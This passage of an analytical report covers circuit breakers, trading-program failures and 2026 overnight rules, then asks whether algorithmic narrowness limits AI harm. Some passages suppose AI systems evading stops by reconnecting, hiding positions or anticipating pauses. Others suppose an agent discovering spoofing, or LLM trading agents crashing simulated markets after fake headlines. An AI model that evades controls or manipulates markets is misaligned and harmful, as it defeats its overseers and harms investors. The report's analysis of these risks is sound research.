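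The market-wide breaker didn't trigger, partly because delays in opening individual shares had made it less sensitive. The S&P 500 was still calculated using the previous Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened on the New York exchange, so the published index fell only 5.2%. SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell by as much as 7.8%, and its holdings were down 8% at their latest prices.

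The exchanges later changed how they reopen shares after a pause. They now limit how far the price can move in the reopening auction, and if the price would exceed that limit, they extend the auction and widen the limit. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, when some exchanges had adopted this method and Nasdaq had not, ETFs reopened this way were less likely to pause again within half an hour. The exchanges list different funds, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

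### March 2020: four halts in ten days

The market-wide breaker acted four times as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The falls below are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began (Eastern) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
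| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading each time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. To stop index futures as well, CME staff had to join a conference call with the stock exchanges and halt trading by hand. They did this about a minute after each halt began, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

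On all four days, the index fell further after trading resumed, and on three it closed below the 7% threshold. In 2010, by contrast, buyers returned to the E-mini within a minute of a five-second pause. The news probably explains this difference more than the length of the pause does, since a pandemic gave investors good reason to think shares were worth less.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did become steadier after each reopening. The group also concluded that volatility settled near its January 2020 level, but the charts in its report support this mainly for ETFs. In ordinary shares, volatility settled at the much higher level typical of that spring. Many of the group's members had also written or applied the rules they were judging.

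### Two mistakes by brokers: Everbright and Citigroup

On 16 August 2013, a trading program at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities produced about 26,000 unintended orders to buy shares in Shanghai in two seconds. The firm was trading ETFs against the ETFs' underlying shares, and the program's function for resending unfilled orders contained an error. Everbright sent orders worth 23.4 billion yuan and bought 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of shares. The Shanghai index rose by almost 6% within minutes.

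China already limited daily price moves in individual shares to 10%. Shares in several of the largest companies hit the limit, which kept their prices from rising further but did not stop the program. A trader at Everbright noticed the unusual trading and received a call from the exchange. He stopped the program about two minutes after it began and cancelled the unfilled orders. Knight's managers received a similar call after about five minutes and took another 40 minutes to stop their router.

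The exchange let the trades stand. Chinese rules barred investors from selling shares on the day they bought them, so Everbright could not quickly exit its position. Instead, it sold index futures and ETFs before telling the public what had happened. China's securities regulator treated this as insider trading and took 523 million yuan from the firm in fines and confiscated gains. Everbright bore most of the direct cost, but investors who had joined the rally without knowing its cause also lost money when prices fell back. Courts later ordered Everbright to compensate some of them.

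On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually during the day. It sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order, and some share indexes dropped sharply for a few minutes.

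The slow algorithm probably prevented a much larger loss, since it had sold less than 1% of the order it received. But in 2010, the mutual fund company's program sped up when trading was heavy. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million for weak controls. As in the Everbright case, people who had traded at poor prices during the disturbance also lost money.

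Both firms stopped the selling or buying themselves, without relying on a market-wide halt, and had enough capital to cover their losses. Those losses were much smaller than Knight's mainly because somebody acted within minutes.

### Two falls without a halt: Treasuries and cryptocurrencies

US government bonds had a flash crash in reverse on 15 October 2014, when their prices rose rapidly and then fell back. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when the price rises, dropped by 16 basis points and then returned almost to where it had started. Automated trading firms did much of the trading. Five US agencies jointly investigated the event and found no single cause.

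Treasury yields reversed without a trading halt, which is good evidence that a fast market can recover without a pause and weakens the case that the CME's five-second pause was necessary in 2010. But Treasury prices moved in small steps with traders active at each price, whereas the E-mini's order book was almost empty when its pause began. Those who had bought Treasuries at the peak bore the loss, and no large firm failed as a result.

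The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 did far more damage to the people involved. Prices fell sharply on exchanges that trade around the clock after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money within about 24 hours, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

A crypto exchange's program typically closes a trader's position as soon as the trader's margin runs low. If a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows enough to hold $10,000 of bitcoin, a 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down further, which may use up another trader's margin seconds later. The crypto traders did not have the delay that helped in 2010, when most demands for payment came in the evening.

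The exchanges had no common circuit breaker to interrupt the selling. It ended after the most vulnerable positions had been closed and other traders bought at the lower prices. Traders who had borrowed lost the most, but some who had bet correctly on a fall also received less than they would have, because some exchanges closed winning positions early when losing traders couldn't pay in full. Binance, the largest exchange, paid about $283 million to compensate customers after some tokens used as collateral fell much further there than elsewhere.

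The crypto crash shows that narrow programs can cause a rapid chain of forced sales when borrowing is high and payment is immediate. A halt might have given traders time to add margin. But no authority had power over all the exchanges, so a halt on one would have left the others open, much as other exchanges stayed open when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in 2010.

### Do halts help?

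Exchanges generally think that circuit breakers work. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarises the industry body's own study of March 2020. The study found that, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. This is useful evidence, but extreme selling often eases after a while anyway. To separate the effect of a halt from that natural easing, researchers would need similar days on which the market fell 7% and stayed open, and there are almost none under the current rules.

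A common objection to circuit breakers is that a threshold can draw prices toward it, because traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts. The clearest US example comes from 27 October 1997, the first time the market-wide breaker triggered. The Dow was down 4.54% when trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and in 24 minutes the index fell another 200 points to the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. Many people in the industry thought afterwards that the prospect of an early close and the small gap between the thresholds had added to the selling.

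In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Later that year, a committee advising the SEC cited evidence from China that selling had intensified near the limit, and suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%.

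The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. It pointed out that the index fell by as much as 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and stopped short of 13% on 16 March. It also argued that prices kept falling after the 7% halts, so 7% did not seem to be a level where they would naturally settle. That last argument doesn't address the magnet effect, which concerns how fast people sell before a halt. Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of trading, one of them after a single second, so there was hardly any trading before them to study. Prices approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March.

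The evidence is still consistent with the view that a threshold is more likely to attract selling if it is close and if crossing it locks investors in until the next day. The current 7% halt lasts only 15 minutes and the next threshold is far below it, so traders have less reason to rush. The 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, has never been reached, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

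Halts can also disrupt trading in related securities. On 24 August 2015, options on an ETF had to stop trading whenever the ETF itself paused. The SEC analysis found that even outside the pauses, options on the affected funds spent longer without firm bids and offers than options on other funds did. General turmoil explains part of the problem, because the gap between bid and offer was also wide for options on SPY, which never paused. That gap averaged $4.22 in the first half hour, compared with 33 cents over the following week.

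Both supporters and critics of halts appeal to the crash of October 1987. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that chaos and system failures had forced improvised halts anyway, and that planned ones would be better. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and doubts the value of halts, argues that a crash comes after investors have imitated one another for months and made the market unstable, so the event that sets it off matters little. If he is right, a 15-minute halt does not remove the underlying cause.

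Hong Kong's experience that month gives the doubters some support. Its stock exchange closed for the rest of the week after the first day of the crash, and share prices fell by about a third when it reopened. The body that guaranteed Hong Kong's index futures needed a rescue. But a closure of four trading days is very different from a pause of a few minutes, and Hong Kong investors had to absorb a week of bad news from abroad all at once.

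Sornette's explanation also fits the 1987 crash better than the flash crash. Prices in May 2010 returned to roughly their earlier level within minutes, which would be surprising if the market had been ready to collapse for months. A short halt seems most useful when the price is plainly wrong and buyers need time to notice. It helps much less when bad news has made investors want to sell, and it can hurt when it blocks trades that would correct a mistake.

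### The rules in 2026

Limit up-limit down became permanent in 2019, and the market-wide thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% became permanent in 2022. CME now reopens index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that share traders can see a futures price five minutes before their own market resumes.

The main change in 2026 is overnight trading. The exchanges scheduled their first overnight sessions, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to begin on 6 December 2026, and five of them had conditional approval (Walia, 2026, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*). A few off-exchange venues already traded at those hours. Overnight trading made up only 0.9% of share volume but had grown by 359% in a year, according to SEC staff figures cited in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

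Overnight trading has looser price bands, which the SEC approved in August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The listing exchange sets them once for the whole night, using the official closing price and the last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the smaller of these prices, and the upper band is 20% above the larger. If a share closes at $60 and its last ordinary trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $54, its bands are $43.20 and $72. Low-priced shares and funds that multiply an index's moves have wider bands.

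Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches an overnight band. The listing exchange may decide to halt the share, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the session. If a share like Procter & Gamble ended the day at $61.50, a faulty program could push it down 20% overnight, to $49.20, and keep selling at that price until somebody intervened. During the day, the same share would normally reach a band after a sudden fall of 5%.

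Nasdaq and NYSE Arca generally accept only limit orders overnight, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). This should make the worst prices of 2010 less likely, because a market order can't sell a share at whatever price is available. The wide bands have a reasonable purpose, since companies often publish news after the close and a tight band could keep the price from adjusting.

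A program like Knight's could be harder to catch at 2 a.m., when fewer people may be watching than on the exchange floor in 2012 and fewer traders will be available to take the other side of its trades. The market-wide circuit breaker doesn't operate at that hour. Index futures have a 7% overnight limit, so in a severe fall they could stop while individual shares kept falling towards their 20% bands, leaving dealers without their usual way to hedge.

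The exchanges describe the overnight bands as a first phase. They plan to collect data on how the sessions work and then propose replacements.

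## Did the narrowness of the algorithms limit the damage?

The programs' narrowness limited the kind of harm they did in both episodes. The losses were financial, and somebody could usually reverse them or pay for them. Narrowness did much less to limit the size of the harm, and in one respect it made both episodes worse. The safeguards around trading programs have changed a great deal since 2010, but nearly all of them rely on the programs being narrow. A pause or a price band, for example, works well against a program that can only place and cancel orders.

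### Four parts of narrowness

The programs were narrow in at least four ways, which had different effects.

| Part of narrowness | 6 May 2010 | 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| A single domain | Kept the harm financial, with little effect on its size | Kept the harm financial, with little effect on its size |
| A small set of actions | Let one pause stop all E-mini trading | Let people stop the router by disconnecting it |
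| Fixed rules without a model of the situation | Made the fall worse | Let the loss keep growing |
| No attempt to continue after being stopped | Helped in futures, made little difference in shares | Limited the loss once people acted |

Knight's router handled only stock orders, so it could not falsify the firm's accounts, deceive its managers or interfere with another company's computers. But this narrowness limited the harm partly because the domain was stock trading. A program that only opens and closes valves at a chemical plant is just as narrow, and its mistakes can kill people. Losses can also be large within finance, because share prices affect margin demands, the value of funds and the survival of firms.

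The programs were easy to stop because they could do harm only by sending orders, and every order had to pass through an exchange or another trading venue, which could refuse it. The venues also kept a record of each trade, so the exchanges could find the ones they wanted to cancel. But sending orders was enough to do a lot of damage at about 1,500 executions a second, Knight's average that morning. The programs' narrowness also ruled out some helpful actions. Knight's executives got rid of the unwanted shares by finding one buyer for all of them, whereas the mutual fund company's program in 2010 could not look for such a buyer when bids on the exchange ran short.

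The fixed rules did the most harm because each program kept following its rule long after the rule had stopped making sense. The mutual fund company's program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Knight's router had no working count of the shares it had already traded.

Fixed rules also had some advantages. A human trader who has lost $100 million may take bigger risks to win it back, but the router traded the same way whether it was making or losing money. It also bought or sold each stock as the customer's order specified, so its purchases and sales nearly balanced.

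The choice of rule mattered more than how broad the program was. The missing checks could have been very simple, with no general understanding of markets. A price limit would have made the selling program safer, and a working counter would have stopped the router. The CME's stop logic was also a narrow program, with fixed rules and no information about Greece or the mood of investors. It worked better than the selling program because it measured the effect of waiting orders on the price, which was more useful than the trading volume that the selling program followed.

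Finally, none of the programs took any action to get around a stop. No E-mini contracts traded during the five-second pause, and Knight's router did not open a new connection after people cut it off. But in shares, partial stops failed even without evasion. The New York Stock Exchange's slow-downs sent sell orders to other exchanges, and Knight's router could still trade other stocks during the 2012 pauses.

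### The case for narrowness

Because the algorithms were narrow, people could be slow and confused and still stop them. Knight's staff took 45 minutes, looked in the wrong places and made matters worse with a failed repair, but disconnecting the router ended the faulty trading. Nobody had to check whether the software had copied itself to another server, hidden some of its positions or borrowed money in Knight's name.

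If the router had opened a new connection whenever somebody closed one, and had kept trading for another 45 minutes, Knight would have lost about $920 million, assuming losses grew in proportion to time. If doubling the trading had quadrupled the loss, the total would have been about $1.84 billion. That is more than the company's equity of about $1.5 billion, so other firms might have had to bear part of the loss. This possibility is the best reason to think that the router's narrowness limited the size of the harm in 2012 as well as its kind, though only after people had acted.

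The harm was also mostly reversible, but only partly because the algorithms were narrow. The exchanges could cancel trades because settlement took days, and Knight could pay because it had capital and then found new investors. The programs that closed traders' positions in the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 were just as narrow, but most of the traders who lost money had no comparable way to get it back.

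### Would a less narrow system have done better?

An essay on Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, treats Knight's loss as a preview of the dangers of autonomous software that can't question its own actions or understand their context. That broader point fits the router well, but the essay wrongly blames a bug in a new program, when the old code caused the trouble and the new code worked.

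Knight's computers already held the information needed to stop the router, spread across the order records, the risk screen and the unread e-mails. A program that could combine these might have detected an error by 9:31, when the firm had bought 42,000 shares against a customer's order for 300. In 2010, a selling program that better took into account the purpose of its trades might have slowed down when the price collapsed without any news, because the mutual fund company did not need to finish its hedge within minutes.

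People are less narrow than the algorithms, but their broader understanding did not guarantee good decisions within a few minutes. In 2010, staff at the trading firms understood the context, and many responded by withdrawing, which left sellers with even fewer buyers. In 2012, Knight's technicians understood that their newest code was the most likely cause, but removing it spread the fault to seven more servers. Still, people ended the trouble in both cases.

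A less narrow system could have more understanding, more possible actions, or both. More understanding with the same actions would probably have helped Knight. More actions without better understanding would have been worse, since the router might have continued on other venues or used up more of the firm's credit. A system with more of both might find profitable tricks that its owner never intended. If told to sell 75,000 contracts at the best possible price, it might discover spoofing, the practice to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly argues that autonomous AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbed market than the algorithms in the 2010 flash crash had, and might even set off instability deliberately. This prediction is plausible, but the crash offers no direct evidence for it.

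Simulations offer a little more. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested traders run by large language models, the general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots. In one experiment with no attacker, a sell program pushed the price down by 2.6%, and the researchers examined how the agents changed the outcome:

- DeepSeek agents began selling once they were losing money. With 200 of them in the market, about a third of runs (32%) ended in a flash crash, and with 300 nearly all did (94%).
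- Gemini agents bought some of what was on offer, but large groups of them still made crashes common: 58% of runs crashed when there were 600 agents, and 92% when there were 800.
- Luna agents did not react to a price change by itself, so crashes were no more common than in a market without agents.

The percentages are a poor guide to real markets. The paper also gives ranges, presumably for different versions of the simulation, that run from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents. But the experiment undermines the idea that a trader with general knowledge will naturally steady a falling market, because the three models all had broad knowledge and behaved very differently. Many copies of one model are also likely to react to a falling price in the same way at the same time, while real traders with different owners and strategies might not.

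Broader systems also have new weaknesses. Fake headlines barely affected the simulated market without agents, but large groups of agents read them and crashed the price. The selling program of 2010 didn't read the news, so nobody could have fooled it this way. Hard limits, much like the ones Knight's router lacked, stopped the agents from causing or deepening crashes when combined with what the paper calls a "fast path".

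### Crashes among simple programs

Even if every program is simple and works as intended, a group of them can produce a crash. Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*, demonstrated this with a simulated market in one asset. It had 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, which followed these rules:

1. Each slow trader acts every 10 to 40 minutes. It either follows the recent price trend or bets that the price will return to the asset's underlying value, and it is more likely to use whichever strategy would have earned more.
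2. Each fast trader acts only if the latest price change was larger than its own threshold, which is somewhere between 0% and 20%.
3. A fast trader that acts buys or sells at random, with equal probability. It chooses a price close to the best bid or offer, and a larger amount if more orders are waiting on the other side.
4. Fast traders' unfilled orders expire after one minute, and no fast trader may hold a position of more than 3,000 units.

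The researchers simulated 1,200 minutes of trading 50 times. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. There were 8.8 crashes per run on average, and none when they removed the fast traders.

The fast traders have no common plan, but they often sell together because so few of them are active at a time. If the thresholds are spread evenly, a price change of 1% activates about five of the 100 fast traders. The chance that all five sell is 1 in 32, which is not rare over 1,200 minutes. If the gap between the best bid and the best offer is also wide, and the slow traders are mostly trying to buy, the price can drop sharply. A 10% fall then activates about 50 fast traders, who are very likely to split fairly evenly between buying and selling. This helps the price recover without a trading pause or any human decision.

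The researchers also let the fast traders' unfilled orders stay in the market for 20 minutes instead of one. Crashes fell from 8.8 to one per run, but their average length rose from 14 minutes to 24. The total time in crashes fell from about 124 minutes per run to 24. A rule against rapid cancellation might therefore make crashes much rarer but longer.

The model shows that narrow programs with position limits can together cause crashes, but it can't show that they did so in 2010. Its fast traders' pricing rule tends to widen the gap between bids and offers, which makes crashes more likely from the start. Its fast traders also choose between buying and selling at random, which real high-frequency traders don't do. Because the comparison removes the fast traders altogether, it can't separate the effect of their speed from that of their particular rules.

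Thousands of small crashes happened in real markets in the same years, and they might seem to provide better evidence of interaction. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 of them in US shares from September to November 2008 and in May 2010. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Slightly more than half were upward spikes. In one of the falls, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares dropped 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered.

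Neil Johnson and colleagues had earlier suggested that interacting algorithms might cause such small crashes. Golub and colleagues blamed market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They found that 67.85% of the crashes began with "intermarket sweep orders", which an exchange may fill immediately without checking for better prices elsewhere. The sender must also send orders to match the best price on each other exchange, but the rule doesn't protect bids below those prices.

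Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares at each of $20.00, $19.80 and $19.50. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $20.00 and 500 at $19.99. A trader who wants to sell 400 shares quickly sends sweep orders for 300 to A and 100 to B. The order at B trades at $20.00, which satisfies the rule. The order at A uses up all three bids, pushing the price there down 2.5% to $19.50, while buyers at B are still bidding $19.99 for 500 shares.

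A further 4.64% of the small crashes came from ordinary orders affected by the same gap in the rule, and 27.51% fit neither category. The study suggests that high-frequency traders were probably responsible for many of the crashes, given their speed, but calls this speculation. Its classification identifies the type of order but not why someone sent it. Programs reacting to one another could also have used sweep orders, so the study weakens the case for interaction but doesn't rule it out.

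*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single large market order moved the best price by at least 0.5%. A person could have sent such an order, so feedback between programs isn't necessary to explain these events. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, so it is hard to be sure what happened within each second. The two studies overlap in the autumn of 2008, so they are not fully independent.

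The evidence of interaction is stronger for the flash crash, because the selling program's pace depended on trading volume, which high-frequency traders inflated by trading among themselves. No one has measured how much this feedback added to the fall. But nobody could have found the danger by testing the selling program alone, because the danger depended on how other traders behaved.

### From the two episodes to the safety of narrow AI

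Someone who takes comfort from the two episodes might argue as follows:

1. The programs involved in 2010 and 2012 were narrow.
2. The harm they did was limited.
3. It was limited because they were narrow.
4. Narrow AI systems resemble these programs in the ways that limited the harm.
5. Therefore, when narrow AI systems fail, the harm will probably be limited too.

The programs were narrow, but Knight's router was hardly AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to perform tasks without being told exactly how. The router followed instructions that programmers had written. It is not clear that any program malfunctioned in 2010. A commentary from PBS, the US public broadcaster, describes the trading programs as doing exactly what their designers intended, which fits the finding that high-frequency traders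 barely changed their behaviour during the fall. The commentary is less accurate when it credits the CME's pause alone with ending the crash, because some shares fell to a cent after the pause.

The harm was limited in both cases, which is partly why people cite them. So they can't show how often failures of narrow programs do only limited harm.

The claim that narrowness limited the damage is the weakest step in the argument. It is convincing for the kind of harm, since a program that can only trade can't damage a power station. But other causes, which didn't depend on the programs being narrow, were at least as important in limiting the size of the harm. The flash crash came more than an hour before the close, Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, and Knight had enough capital to survive until its rescue.

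Aguirre makes a similar distinction in comparing narrow AI to conventional software. Both have predictable scope and behaviour, but their results can be unpredictable. A chess program may make an unexpected move, but it will only play chess. Similarly, Knight could be confident that its router would only trade, but had no idea that it would trade $6.65 billion of shares.

How closely other narrow AI systems resemble these trading algorithms depends on what they control. Aguirre suggests that regulators should probably give an expert AI system for virology extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions itself. Its advice could help somebody make a dangerous virus, and an outbreak can't be cancelled afterwards the way an exchange can cancel trades. The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a narrow system's failure will tend to stay within its domain. How bad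 the failure can get depends on the domain and the safeguards around it.

### Aguirre's criterion and Bostrom's lessons

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes strict liability for the developers of such systems, which would make them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers could qualify for ordinary liability, which depends on fault, if their system lacked one of the three properties, and would qualify more easily if it lacked two.

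Knight's router was autonomous because it sent orders without a person approving them, but it was neither general nor very capable. It falls well outside Aguirre's most dangerous category, which is systems with all three properties. Its failure was serious for one company but did not threaten society, which is consistent with his criterion but a weak test of it. Systems with two of the properties are harder cases, such as a narrow, autonomous trading program that is far better than any human at predicting and exploiting other traders.

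Aguirre doesn't treat narrow autonomous systems as harmless. He expects a self-driving car, for example, to remain under the significant regulation it already faces. Knight was likewise subject to the market access rule, and its loss shows that such regulation helps only if firms comply. In the flash crash, by contrast, regulators who applied the criterion to each program separately would probably have found none of them especially dangerous, even though the programs together helped to cause the crash.

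The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew three lessons from the flash crash in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first was that simple components can interact in complicated and unexpected ways, so risk can build up unnoticed as people add new ones. The second was that a program will keep applying a sensible assumption even after it becomes false, as the selling program did when it treated volume as a sign of willing buyers. The third was that automation also helped to end the crash, because the CME had prepared for events too fast for people to handle.

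The evidence strongly supports the second lesson, and Knight's router fits it too. The third lesson is right about stop logic, but the recovery as a whole was less automatic than Bostrom's short account suggests. People restored normal trading in shares, and they also had to stop Knight's router. The two episodes support having both automatic limits for the first seconds and people who can deal with whatever the limits miss.

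Bostrom called the 2010 crash a digression, since the programs were not especially intelligent and the threat they posed was fundamentally different from that of a superintelligent machine. He did not use it to argue that narrow systems are safe. Stop logic worked against programs that could not anticipate or get around it, so its success is little evidence that a similar pause would contain a more capable AI that could do both.

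### The crash in recent writing on AI agents

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 cite the flash crash as a warning about AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for their users. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents it as a case study alongside research on how groups of learning systems can become unstable. In some of the mathematical models it reviews, chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Its authors knew of no one who had seen such dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of the time. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* opens its case study of the crash with nearly the same sentence, so the two reports probably didn't judge the crash's importance independently.

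*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for people gradually losing control of AI. It argues that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden leap in capability, because automated trading had spread over many years before the market collapsed within minutes. The crash does show that gradual change can lead to sudden failure. But it is a much weaker precedent for losing control, since people regained control within about 20 minutes and, as the paper acknowledges, the crash caused no loss of life or human autonomy.

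*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question. It notes that language models did not drive the 2010 crash, and it focuses on many agents responding to the same signal at once. For example, one seller's small price cut might lead many shopping agents to switch to that seller, and other sellers' agents might then react to the switch. The paper argues that AI agents could bring feedback as fast as that in financial flash crashes to areas outside high-frequency trading.

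Shopping agents could be as narrow as the programs of 2010 and still be harder to contain. Every E-mini order went through a single exchange, which could pause them all for five seconds. Shopping agents that deal with thousands of separate websites may have no common point where anyone could pause them, and their users may have no clearing house to rely on and no rule for cancelling trades.
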